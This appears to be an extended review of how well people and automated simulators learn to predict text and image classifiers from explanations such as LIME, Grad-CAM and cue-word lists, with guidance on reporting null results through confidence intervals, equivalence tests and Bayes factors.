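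People can already guess that "boring" matters more than "the", and an approximate rule is enough to beat chance. Highlights can also convey far more than the model's output, since each one points to particular words. In principle, explanations should therefore be most useful when the outputs alone can't teach the rule. But people may be unable to apply a rule with many parts even when they can see them all. Arora and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose participants could simulate a linear model of property prices with two features but not one with eight.

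### Fifteen images

Colin and colleagues tested about 240 people on each of three image classifiers, in eight groups of about 30. Everyone completed three sessions, each with five training images followed by seven test images without explanations. Six groups each saw training images with highlights from a different explanation method. The seventh saw no explanations. The eighth saw highlights that marked visually striking parts of the image and had no connection to the classifier.

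The classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves, kit foxes from red foxes, and leaves of one plant family from leaves of another. The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers balanced the dog and fox images by error, but not the leaf images, because participants did not know which family a leaf belonged to.

The table shows each group's accuracy averaged over the three sessions. The F statistic compares the variation between the eight group averages with the variation within the groups, and is close to 1 when the conditions make no difference.

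| Task | No explanation | Uninformative highlights | Highest-scoring method | Test across all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | Grad-CAM, 82.5% | F(7,234) = 9.19, p < .001 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | SmoothGrad, 85.0% | F(7,232) = 4.29, p < .001 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | Saliency, 60.0% | F(7,233) = 1.26, p > .05 |

People can evidently learn to predict a classifier from very few examples. After only five images, participants given Grad-CAM explanations predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those without explanations. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the output. Over all three sessions, three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation, by 12 to 21 points. Three methods also helped significantly on leaves, by 8 to 10 points.

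On the foxes, the groups shown one of the six methods scored 0 to 6 points below the no-explanation group. If scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the earlier example of a 20-item test, the study could reliably detect a gain of about 9 points, and a true gain of more than about 7 points is unlikely even for the highest-scoring method. This null result is therefore more informative than those from the small text studies.

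Colin and colleagues suggest that highlights failed on the foxes because they show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A highlight on a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or color matters. In support, they report that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This comparison covers only three tasks, which also differ in other ways, so the explanation is only a plausible hypothesis. The same problem could arise with text. A highlight on "not" shows that the word counted, but not how the classifier combined it with the words around it.

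In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 465 people, twice as many training images (5, 10 and 15 in the three sessions) and different explanation methods. On huskies and wolves, people averaged 68% without explanations and 85% with the researchers' own method, a significant gain. The averages were 69% with ACE and 61% with CRAFT, two established methods. All the groups studied the same number of images, so the difference came from the explanations.

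On the two fox species, Geng and colleagues again found no significant difference between groups (p = .058). But their no-explanation group averaged 86%, compared with 60% in the original study. The longer training can't be the reason, because people already scored 84% after the first five images. The images were probably easier to predict, perhaps because the classifier got fewer of them wrong. Such a high baseline also leaves little room for explanations to improve scores.

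These results don't carry over directly to text. The background is visible in every picture of a husky or wolf, so people can learn something about every test image from each training image. A highlighted word in one review is useful only if the same word, or a similar one, appears in another. The husky classifier's rule also uses a single feature, while a text classifier may add up small contributions from hundreds of words. Finally, people can study 15 images in a few minutes, but 40 film reviews take a long time to read.

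### 225 inputs and still close to guessing

Arora and colleagues chose a task about which people have few preconceptions. Their classifiers labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people can do with only about 60% accuracy. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, was 87.8% accurate. A classifier based on BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, was 89.8% accurate.

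The 173 participants each worked with one classifier, in groups of about 25. Two groups saw no explanations, one for each classifier, and the other five saw different kinds. Everyone worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, participants went through three steps:

1. They guessed the classifier's output.
2. They saw the real output and the classifier's confidence in it. On training reviews, the explanation groups also saw highlights.
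3. They had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident, and watched its output and confidence change as they typed. They were not allowed to change the hotel experience that the review described.

People made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each of them saw the classifier's output for about 225 different inputs. Pruthi and colleagues had proposed this kind of live querying.

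The next table shows each explanation's effect compared with no explanation, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers only the test reviews and shows how much further people with explanations lowered the classifier's confidence.

| Classifier and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Reduction in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model: its own word weights | +2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) | +2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
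| BERT: LIME | −0.0 (−5.5 to 5.4) | −2.9 (−8.6 to 2.8) |
| BERT: integrated gradients | −1.2 (−9.9 to 3.1) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |
| BERT: word weights from a linear imitation | +3.4 (−2.0 to 8.8) | +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7) |
| BERT: the same weights plus a list of cue words | −1.7 (−6.9 to 3.6) | +14.3 (8.7 to 19.9) |

No explanation significantly improved simulation accuracy, and all seven groups averaged between 53% and 61%. Suppose someone ignores the classifier, labels 60% of reviews correctly, and makes mistakes unrelated to the classifier's. On an ordinary sample, this person would match BERT on 0.6 × 0.898 + 0.4 × 0.102, or about 58% of reviews. The BERT group without explanations scored 57.1%. Participants therefore seem to have learned almost nothing that helped them predict the output, even though they saw far more inputs than people in the other text studies. But most of those inputs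 were edited versions of the same 30 reviews, so they were much less varied than 225 separate reviews.

Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants could test their ideas and because even the simple linear model proved hard to simulate. The intervals are narrower than in the small text studies, but two things weaken the conclusion. First, accuracy is averaged over all 30 guesses, including the first few, when people had seen hardly any explanations. If the benefit grew steadily from zero, the average would be half the final benefit, so the upper limit of 5.4 points for LIME would be compatible with a final gain of about 11 points. Second, the intervals may be too narrow because the statistical model leaves out differences in skill between people.

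### Editing reviews instead of predicting outputs

Arora and colleagues argue that predicting outputs is a demanding test, because people may learn what some words do without learning how all the words combine. The linear model shows the difference. It computes

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_V c_V

where c is how strongly each of V words features in the review, w is the word's weight, and b is a constant. The output is "fake" if the score is above zero and "genuine" otherwise. To predict it reliably, a person needs a rough idea of the whole sum. To lower the model's confidence, it is enough to know one or two words with large weights and to add or remove them.

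The list of cue words gave people this knowledge directly. To make it, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched BERT's output on 88.2% of them. The list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, and people saw it only during training. On the test reviews, people who had seen the list lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average and reversed its output on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% in the group without explanations. About 18% of the test insertions by people who had seen the list contained a cue word, so they had remembered at least part of it.

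The estimated effect of 14.3 points is about five standard errors from zero, and it would still be significant if the true standard error were twice as large. Yet these people predicted BERT's output no better than people without explanations. A study that measured only simulation accuracy would have reported a null result, even though people had learned something useful from the explanation.

The editing task is also a limited measure of understanding. It favors explanations that list influential words, because such a list nearly tells participants what to edit. Participants could also see the classifier's confidence change during the test, so they could try one word after another until something worked. Someone can therefore score well by knowing which words to try, without understanding how the classifier decides.

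Most of the other explanations did not clearly help with editing either. LIME made no significant difference during training or in the test. Integrated gradients helped people lower BERT's confidence by 6.7 points more than the control group did while the highlights were visible, but the advantage disappeared once they were removed. People probably did not ignore the highlights, since with LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the 20% most strongly highlighted.

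The evidence for the linear model's word weights is weaker than Arora and colleagues suggest. They write that the group shown these weights lowered the model's confidence in the test by 3.0 points more than the control group, a difference significant at the 0.05 level. Their table gives an effect of 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and marks it as significant only at the 0.10 level. They also write that word weights from the linear imitation helped people edit the test reviews, but the interval for that effect runs from −0.7 to 10.7. Both effects may be real, but the list of cue words is the only explanation with a clear effect once people could no longer see it.

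### Weighing the reasons for the null results

Having too few participants is enough to explain the null results of Hase and Bansal and of Pruthi and colleagues. Neither study could reliably detect a difference below about 13 points. Small studies can miss even very large effects. In the husky task, scores within Geng and colleagues' groups had standard deviations of 17 to 24 points. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 19 points, a study would miss a gain as large as Grad-CAM's 21 points about one time in three. Sample size accounts less convincingly for the hotel-review study's results, because the intervals exclude average gains of more than 3 to 9 points, depending on the type of explanation shown.

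People learned the husky classifier from five images but failed to learn BERT from 225 inputs, so the number of examples can't be the only factor. The complexity of the rule and how often its parts recur across examples seem to matter more. Factors other than the number of examples probably matter for simple rules too. The restaurant-review classifier only added up word scores from a fixed list, and explanations still produced no significant gain after 20 examples. None of the text studies varied the number of learning examples, so this evidence is indirect.

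Simulation accuracy was clearly insensitive in at least one setting, where it didn't reflect what people had learned from the cue words. But it changed a lot with explanations in the husky task, and with random noise in the restaurant-review classifier. Researchers can check a test's sensitivity by making some explanations worse on purpose. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, for example, varied the overlap between the highlighted region and the one that truly determined the class, using 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% for different groups of participants. If scores don't fall even at 55% overlap, the test probably can't distinguish good explanations from mediocre ones.

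The remaining possibility is that the explanations don't teach people much. The hotel-review study is the best evidence of this for LIME on text. People used LIME's highlights, had hundreds of chances to test their ideas, and took an editing test on which another kind of explanation helped, but they did no better than people without explanations on either measure. However, the study covers a single task, chosen because people find it hard, and LIME could still help modestly on film reviews without contradicting any of these studies' findings.

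## Using models as students in place of people

A person can study a few dozen examples in one session, but a machine learning model can study thousands. Several groups of researchers have therefore run simulation studies with models in place of participants, and some have found clear differences between explanation methods. These differences would be very useful if the methods that help a model also helped people, but for text classifiers there is almost no evidence that they do.

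### Teaching a student model

In the automated version of their study, Pruthi and colleagues trained student models to imitate their film-review classifier. Most students learned from 1,000 to 8,000 reviews paired with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new reviews. Some also learned from highlights on the 10% of words that an explanation method ranked highest. No student received highlights during the test.

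A model doesn't know what a highlight means, so the researchers had to build highlights into the training, during which a model adjusts its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss. They did this in two ways. *Attention regularization* adds a penalty when the student's attention weights differ from the highlights:

loss = −log p(output | text) + λ × KL(highlights ‖ attention)

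The first term is small when the student gives the classifier's actual output a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is close to zero when the student spreads its attention evenly over the highlighted words and almost ignores the rest. The weight λ sets how much the KL penalty counts.

*Multitask learning* gives the student a second job, which is to work out which words the explanation method highlighted:

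loss = −log p(output | text) − log p(highlights | text)

The student uses the same network for both jobs, so learning to find the highlighted words can change how it processes the text.

The table shows simulation accuracy for two kinds of student model, BERT-base trained with attention regularization and a BiLSTM trained with multitask learning. The BiLSTM is a simpler network that processes text word by word in both directions and has no attention weights.

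| Highlights | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

With 1,000 reviews, attention highlights raised BERT-base's accuracy by 2.4 points, while LIME made almost no difference. Attention highlights also did well with the BiLSTM, which is some evidence against the concern that attention regularization favors them.

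The trivial highlights are a label-leakage baseline, a longer version of the first-word code. They mark the first 10% of the words if the output is positive and the next 10% if it is negative. The code was useless when the test had no highlights, and BERT-base did much worse with it than with no highlights.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations don't outperform the no-explanation control. The table supports this for BERT-base, but the BiLSTM gained 6.3 points from trivial explanations, slightly more than from LIME. Even random highlights added 4.7 points. The extra task of finding highlighted words may have helped this weaker student regardless of which words were highlighted. Attention explanations improved the BiLSTM by 7.0 points over no explanations, but by only 2.3 points over random highlights.

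The students were also tested on reviews from the classifier's ordinary test data, while people took an error-balanced test. Labeling every review correctly matches the classifier's output 93.5% of the time on the ordinary data, but no more often than guessing on the error-balanced test. Most of BERT-base's improvement from 91.5% to 93.9% could therefore come from getting better at judging film reviews, not from learning where the classifier goes wrong.

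The students' scores depend on the quality of the highlights. In a separate experiment with 600 examples, phrases that people had marked as reasons for a review's sentiment raised a BERT-base student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the marks (correlation −0.72).

### How far the automated rankings agree

A ranking of explanation methods is more credible if it doesn't depend on the choice of student. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time:

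τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

Changing technical settings, such as the size of a student's network, hardly affected the ranking (average τ = 0.95). Switching between attention regularization and multitask learning mattered more (0.64). Agreement between different types of student averaged 0.65 with attention regularization and 0.47 with multitask learning. The average across all combinations of student and training method was 0.52, which the researchers call high agreement, although it means that about one pair in four was reversed.

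LIME's ranking depends heavily on the kind of evaluation. The researchers also scored the methods with two deletion tests, which measure how much the classifier's output changes when it receives only the highlighted words, or everything except them. LIME came first in both, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it fits its linear model to texts with words deleted.

### Why the human study could not check the ranking

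Suppose attention highlights helped people as much as they helped BERT-base, by 2.4 points, and that people's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The sample-size formula then gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × (12 / 2.4)² = 392

A study would need about 390 people per arm, plus a no-explanation arm, which the human film-review study lacked. With ten people per arm, a study would find a significant difference only about 7% of the time.

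This calculation assumes that a 2.4-point gain for a model corresponds to a 2.4-point gain for people. It might be fairer to compare the share of errors that explanations eliminate. BERT-base's error rate fell from 8.5% to 6.1%, a reduction of 28%. The same reduction in people with a 30% error rate would be a gain of about 8.5 points, and a study would need just over 30 people per arm to detect it. Nobody knows which conversion is right, but ten people per arm are too few under either.

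The human results are too imprecise to confirm or refute the automated ranking of attention and LIME. People scored 1 point higher with attention than with LIME. If each group had ten people, the published p-value implies a 95% interval for this difference of about −12 to +14 points. The corresponding difference for BERT-base, 2.6 points, is well inside that range, but so are zero and a large advantage for LIME.

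### Training an agent on what a participant would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called SimEvals. The researcher trains a separate model, the agent, on the information that a participant in a planned study would see, including the explanations. The agent then answers new questions, again with explanations included in its input. If it does much better with one explanation method than with another, the first method provides more usable information for the task and is a better candidate for a human study.

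They compared agents with people on three tasks, all with tabular data:

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output of an income classifier | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor rules | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether increasing a feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
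| Detect an error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the curves serve as the explanation. In the first two tasks, the agents had 16 training examples. In the third, each question included information about 1,000 data points.

The human scores for the first task come from Hase and Bansal and are weak evidence that agents can stand in for people. Three conditions will fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and people's scores with LIME and anchor rules did not differ significantly. The human scores also combine the forward and counterfactual tests, while the agent did only forward simulation. The agent saw an explanation with every test item, which people in the forward test did not. With 100 training examples and LIME, the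 agent got every test item right, so LIME's weights probably revealed the classifier's output.

The other two comparisons are more convincing. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers for each task, 20 per condition, and found significant differences between conditions where the agents had shown large ones. On the second task, for example, the agent did 39 points better with LIME than without explanations, and people did 21 points better.

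Smaller differences between agents predict human results less reliably. On the third task, the agent scored about 9 points higher with LIME than with model outputs alone, but people's scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and they intend SimEvals to inform human studies, not replace them. Among the film-review students based on BERT, real explanation methods mostly differed by 1 to 3 points.

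### Language models as simulators

A large language model can act as a simulator without extra training because it can read the learning examples in its prompt. Poché and colleagues used this approach in the 2025 ConSim study to compare concept-based explanations. A concept here is a pattern in the classifier's internal activity, which the simulator receives as a short description, such as the words that activate it most strongly.

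Automation let the researchers run 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Within each setting, they compared the methods in pairs, counted the one with the higher simulation accuracy as the winner, and ranked the methods by their wins. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, while PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. Two other simulators gave similar rankings.

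When GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, neither explanations nor learning examples detectably changed its accuracy. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. They acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

In a replication from September 2026, Poché and colleagues examined this shortcut using four smaller simulators and six datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the items. Some simulators received only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's outputs, yet still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct outputs would have to match 40% of its errors to reach that score. These simulators had no information about this classifier, so many of the same texts must have misled both, or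 both must have disagreed with the dataset's labels in the same places.

Explanations added little to these scores. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every type of explanation. Ten methods for scoring word importance performed almost equally well. LIME ranked first with one simulator, but its average lead over the other methods was at most 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant after correction.

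The content of an explanation could matter little. In a task about short biographies, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that class. Average accuracy on the set of classes that included dentists was 71.2% with both methods.

The shortcut was clearest on film reviews, where the simulators' predictions nearly always matched the true label and so matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time. Crowdworkers in the human film-review study averaged 68% to 75% on their error-balanced test. The two studies used different classifiers and examples, but these simulators don't seem to approach the task as those people did. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate a classifier generally lowered its scores.

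### What hidden class names reward

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" blocks this shortcut, but it rewards explanations that merely reveal what the labels mean.

Poché and colleagues showed this with a label-leakage baseline that only names the predicted class. When the class names were hidden, the baseline beat the best real concept method by 2.2 points and giving no explanation by 13.8. When the names were visible, it differed from giving no explanation by only 0.2 points, so almost all of its advantage came from decoding the labels.

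Real explanations can benefit in the same way. When class names were hidden, the best concept method beat no explanation by about 11.6 points, compared with typically 1 to 3 points when names were visible. We can't tell how much of the larger gain reflects knowledge of the classifier. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve this, since a word like "teeth" identifies a dentist just as well.

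The researchers make five recommendations for automated studies:

- Include many of the classifier's errors, so that simply solving the task doesn't earn a high score.
- Include a label-leakage baseline. A real explanation method should be able to beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the experiment with enough different samples to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
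- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, though they would also be better at solving the task directly.

Different kinds of automated study can also lead to different conclusions about the same explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares an LLM simulator with a student model trained in a similar way to those of Pruthi and colleagues. Each explanation was the sentence that had most influenced a language model's answer to a question about a passage. These explanations raised the simulator's exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but changed the student's by only −1.0 to +0.2 points. Only the simulator was given the explanation when making its predictions.

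### Tracing the claim that automated scores match human ones

Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026), uses a student-like agent model to compare types of highlights. Sun writes, citing Pruthi and colleagues, that automated simulatability "correlates strongly with human studies, providing a reliable proxy" for them. The relevant chapter reprints a paper by Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which cites the same work for the idea that a model can act as a surrogate for human understanding.

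Pruthi and colleagues report no correlation between student models' results and people's. After training on 1,000 reviews, BERT-base did best with attention highlights, then LIME, then random ones. People in their human study did best with random highlights, then attention, then LIME, so two of the three pairs were reversed. None of the differences among people's results was significant, so the reversals are not evidence against automated evaluation either. The correlation of −0.72 in their paper is between a student model's accuracy and the noise in its highlights, and involves no predictions by people.

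They also describe validation against human judgment as "inherently difficult" and advise researchers to check explanations with the intended users wherever possible. A year later, Arora and colleagues, including Pruthi, wrote that they knew of no automated metric shown to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality. They discussed the student-teacher method in the same part of the paper.

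Sun also makes an important change to the method by showing the agent highlights during the test as well as in training. The position of a highlight can reveal the output, as the trivial highlights show, though the earlier paper defends the change because highlights contain no words beyond those in the input. The thesis chapter recommends human studies to check whether its automated measures match how useful explanations are in practice.

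The claim of a strong correlation may come from a different study. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) attribute a "moderate to high correlation" between automated and human scores to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, by Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020). Hase, Zhang and colleagues studied written explanations, which simulators could see while making their predictions. Three of the researchers acted as simulators on 600 data points, and crowdworkers rated the quality of explanations.

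The crowdworkers' ratings correlated with the model simulators' accuracy, but not well with the scores that the researchers had adjusted for label leakage. The researchers point out that good explanations tend to reveal the label, so leakage could explain the correlation with accuracy. We can learn little from these results about whether a student model can predict which highlights will teach people most.

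### Evidence that would validate a substitute

A direct test would give people and models the same classifier, learning examples, explanations and test items. Researchers would then compare how much each explanation method improved the accuracy of each group. Both groups should learn from the same number of examples, because a method that helps a student with 1,000 reviews may not help one with 40.

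The test would have to cover more explanation methods than human studies of text classifiers usually include. With four methods, even identical rankings have a two-sided p-value of .083, compared with .017 for five. Some of the methods should be deliberately useless, such as random highlights and a label-leakage baseline, because a good substitute has to identify the explanations that don't help people.

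Each human arm must also be large enough, since noise in the human averages weakens their correlation with an automated measure. Suppose the methods' true effects on people have a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12. Even a perfect automated measure would then have a correlation with the human averages of only about 0.62 with ten people per arm, and about 0.87 with 50. A low correlation in a small study could therefore result from noise in the human data.

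Researchers could start more cheaply by checking whether models reproduce results that are already clear in people. In the image studies by Colin and colleagues, highlights greatly improved people's predictions for the husky classifier but not for the fox classifier. In the hotel-review study by Arora and colleagues, a list of cue words helped people lower the classifier's confidence but did not help them predict its outputs. A model that became much better at predicting those outputs after reading the same list would be a poor substitute for people on that task.

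It would also help to compare predictions on individual items. A model and a group of people could both average 70% while making different mistakes, and an explanation that corrects the model's mistakes might not help the people. Researchers should also record the model's predictions about new explanation methods before collecting human data. Otherwise, they could adjust the prompt or the training until the automated ranking matched the human one, and the match might not hold for the next method.

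## Stating what a null result supports and planning a study that can answer

Researchers can make a null result more informative by stating which effects their data rule out. An equivalence test can sometimes support the stronger claim that a difference is too small to matter. Supporting that claim takes more participants than most studies of text classifiers have had, so researchers need to plan for it before they start.

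### What to report besides the p-value

A full report of a null result gives the estimate, its confidence interval, the minimum detectable difference and the effects that the data rule out. For LIME on film reviews, Hase and Bansal's figures would support this statement:

> People's accuracy on text rose by 1.0 percentage points after they saw LIME explanations (95% interval −8.6 to +10.6). The study had 80% power to detect a change of about 14 points. A loss of more than 9 points or a gain of more than 11 is implausible, but the data do not show whether LIME raises accuracy by 5 points, lowers it by 5 points or has no effect.

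"LIME does not help people predict text classifiers" is shorter, but it claims much more than the data support.

Some recent papers report null results in this way. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested warnings for AI agents whose software tools return faulty results. They found no clear difference in three comparisons between versions of the warning. They report the intervals and a minimum detectable effect of about 18 points, and describe the results as "bounding rather than establishing equivalence".

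Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automated scores for explanations with ratings from 167 people. They had about 2,000 ratings but only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, and they state that this gave them 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.5. They consider correlations below 0.3 of little practical use. Readers can therefore tell that the study could easily have missed a correlation of 0.4, which might be useful.

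### Why observed power adds nothing

Some researchers follow a null result with the post-hoc power analysis described earlier, which treats the observed difference as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles recommending some form of power calculation after the experiment in 19 scientific journals, and they show why this version can't help. Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test, observed power is

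P(Z > 1.96 − z) + P(Z < −1.96 − z)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. The table shows the results for the film-review study by Pruthi and colleagues.

| Comparison | p | Observed power |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlights and attention | .14 | 31% |
| Random highlights and LIME | .35 | 15% |
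| LIME and attention | .87 | 5% |

People who use observed power usually reason that a null result is better evidence of no effect when power was high. By that logic, the first row would be the best evidence of no difference, even though its p-value is the smallest and is therefore the strongest evidence of a difference. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

They give a similar warning about the minimum detectable difference, which some researchers treat as an upper limit on the true effect. If each arm of the film-review study had ten people, the p-value of .14 implies a minimum detectable difference of about 11 points between random highlights and attention. The 95% interval extends to +14, so a true difference of 13 points is compatible with the data even though the study had more than 80% power to detect it.

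Some power calculations are still useful after a study. For example, readers can calculate the minimum detectable difference from the study's standard error. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to all calculations made after data collection.

### Testing whether a difference is small enough to ignore

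No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, short of measuring the entire population. Researchers can, however, test whether it is smaller than a margin they chose in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, which consists of two one-sided tests. For an observed difference d, a margin m and a standard error SE, researchers calculate

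z_L = (d + m) / SE and z_U = (d − m) / SE

The first test asks whether the data rule out a loss of m or more, which requires z_L to be at least 1.645. The second asks whether they rule out a gain of m or more, which requires z_U to be at most −1.645. If both tests succeed, the researchers can conclude at the 5% level that the difference is smaller than m in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. (Small samples need slightly larger cutoffs than 1.645.)

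Combined with an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test can have four outcomes:

- The difference is not significant and is equivalent to zero within the margin.
- The difference is significant and not equivalent, so there is an effect and it may be large enough to matter.
- The difference is both significant and equivalent, so there is an effect but it is too small to matter.
- The difference is neither significant nor equivalent, and the question remains open.

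For LIME on text, d is 0.99 and the standard error is 4.89, so the 90% interval runs from about −7 to +9 points. With a margin of 5 points, z_L is 1.23 and z_U is −0.82. Neither test succeeds, and the result belongs in the last group.

With a margin of 10 points, both tests are significant (the larger p-value is .033), which rules out a gain of 10 points at the 5% level. The 95% interval still includes a gain of 10 because it leaves only 2.5% in each tail. The evidence against a 10-point gain is weaker than it looks because only about four people saw LIME explanations with text. An interval that accounts for such a small group would run from about −10.5 to +12.5.

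The next table shows the narrowest margin within which each method's effect on text would count as equivalent to zero.

| Method, on text | 90% interval | Narrowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −7.1 to +9.0 | 9.0 |
| Anchor | −6.2 to +9.6 | 9.6 |
| Prototype | −4.4 to +11.8 | 11.8 |
| Decision Boundary | −13.1 to +9.2 | 13.1 |
| Composite | −5.5 to +13.1 | 13.1 |

None of the five comes close to equivalence within 5 points. The last column helps in judging the study's precision, but researchers who pick the margin after seeing these numbers can always find one that gives the conclusion they want.

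Hase and Bansal's result on ratings is more informative, but it also shows that whether an effect counts as negligible can depend on the unit of measurement. For film reviews, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy per rating step runs from roughly −2 to +4.5 points, which is within a 5-point margin. In a second analysis, they adjusted for how each person used the scale and estimated the change in accuracy per standard deviation in ratings. That 95% interval runs from −3.9 to +12.2 points, so a useful association remains possible.

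### Choosing the margin

In medicine, researchers can ask patients how large a change matters to them. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients start to say they feel slightly better after a change of about 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Nobody has done the equivalent for explanations of text classifiers.

Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 standard deviations, or 4.5 points if scores have a standard deviation of 10.8. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, is stricter and argues that the minimum has to come from the scientific question, not from the data or a general default. His objection is reasonable, because a study's budget doesn't determine whether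 a 4-point gain would be useful. But if researchers state their margin, even a somewhat arbitrary one, readers can at least disagree with it.

Replications can also test against the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. For Hase and Bansal's test of LIME on tabular data, this would be a gain of about 7 points. If a larger study ruled out gains of 7 points or more, the original study would have been too small to reliably detect any remaining effect.

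### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A value of 4 means the data are four times as probable if explanations have an effect as if they have none, and a value of 1/4 means the reverse. By convention, values above 3 or below 1/3 count as substantial evidence, and values in between are inconclusive.

Researchers need to state how large they expect the effect to be if it exists, but they don't need to name a smallest effect that matters. Dienes describes three ways to express that expectation. A uniform distribution makes all gains up to some maximum equally plausible, a normal distribution centers on a likely value, and a half-normal distribution allows only gains and makes small ones the most plausible.

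The choice matters a great deal for LIME on text:

| What the hypothesis predicts | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, typical gain of 5 points | 0.79 |
| Half-normal, typical gain of 10 points | 0.51 |
| Half-normal, typical gain of 20 points | 0.28 |
| Any gain from 0 to 37 points, all equally plausible | 0.19 |

The data hardly distinguish a typical gain of 5 points from no effect, but they count against a hypothesis that predicts very large gains. The last row assumes that explanations could raise accuracy anywhere from the starting 62.7% to 100%. The evidence for no effect looks good in that row only because the hypothesis spreads its predictions over many gains that were never likely. A Bayes factor therefore means little unless the researchers justify the prediction behind it.

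*Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) shows that, judged by Bayes factors, a null result from a high-powered study can provide almost no evidence that there is no effect, while one from a low-powered study can provide substantial evidence. In practice, most null results seem to be inconclusive. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 55 nonsignificant results from 12 studies. About 76% had Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3, and 20% provided substantial evidence of no effect.

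### A two-point gain described as consistent

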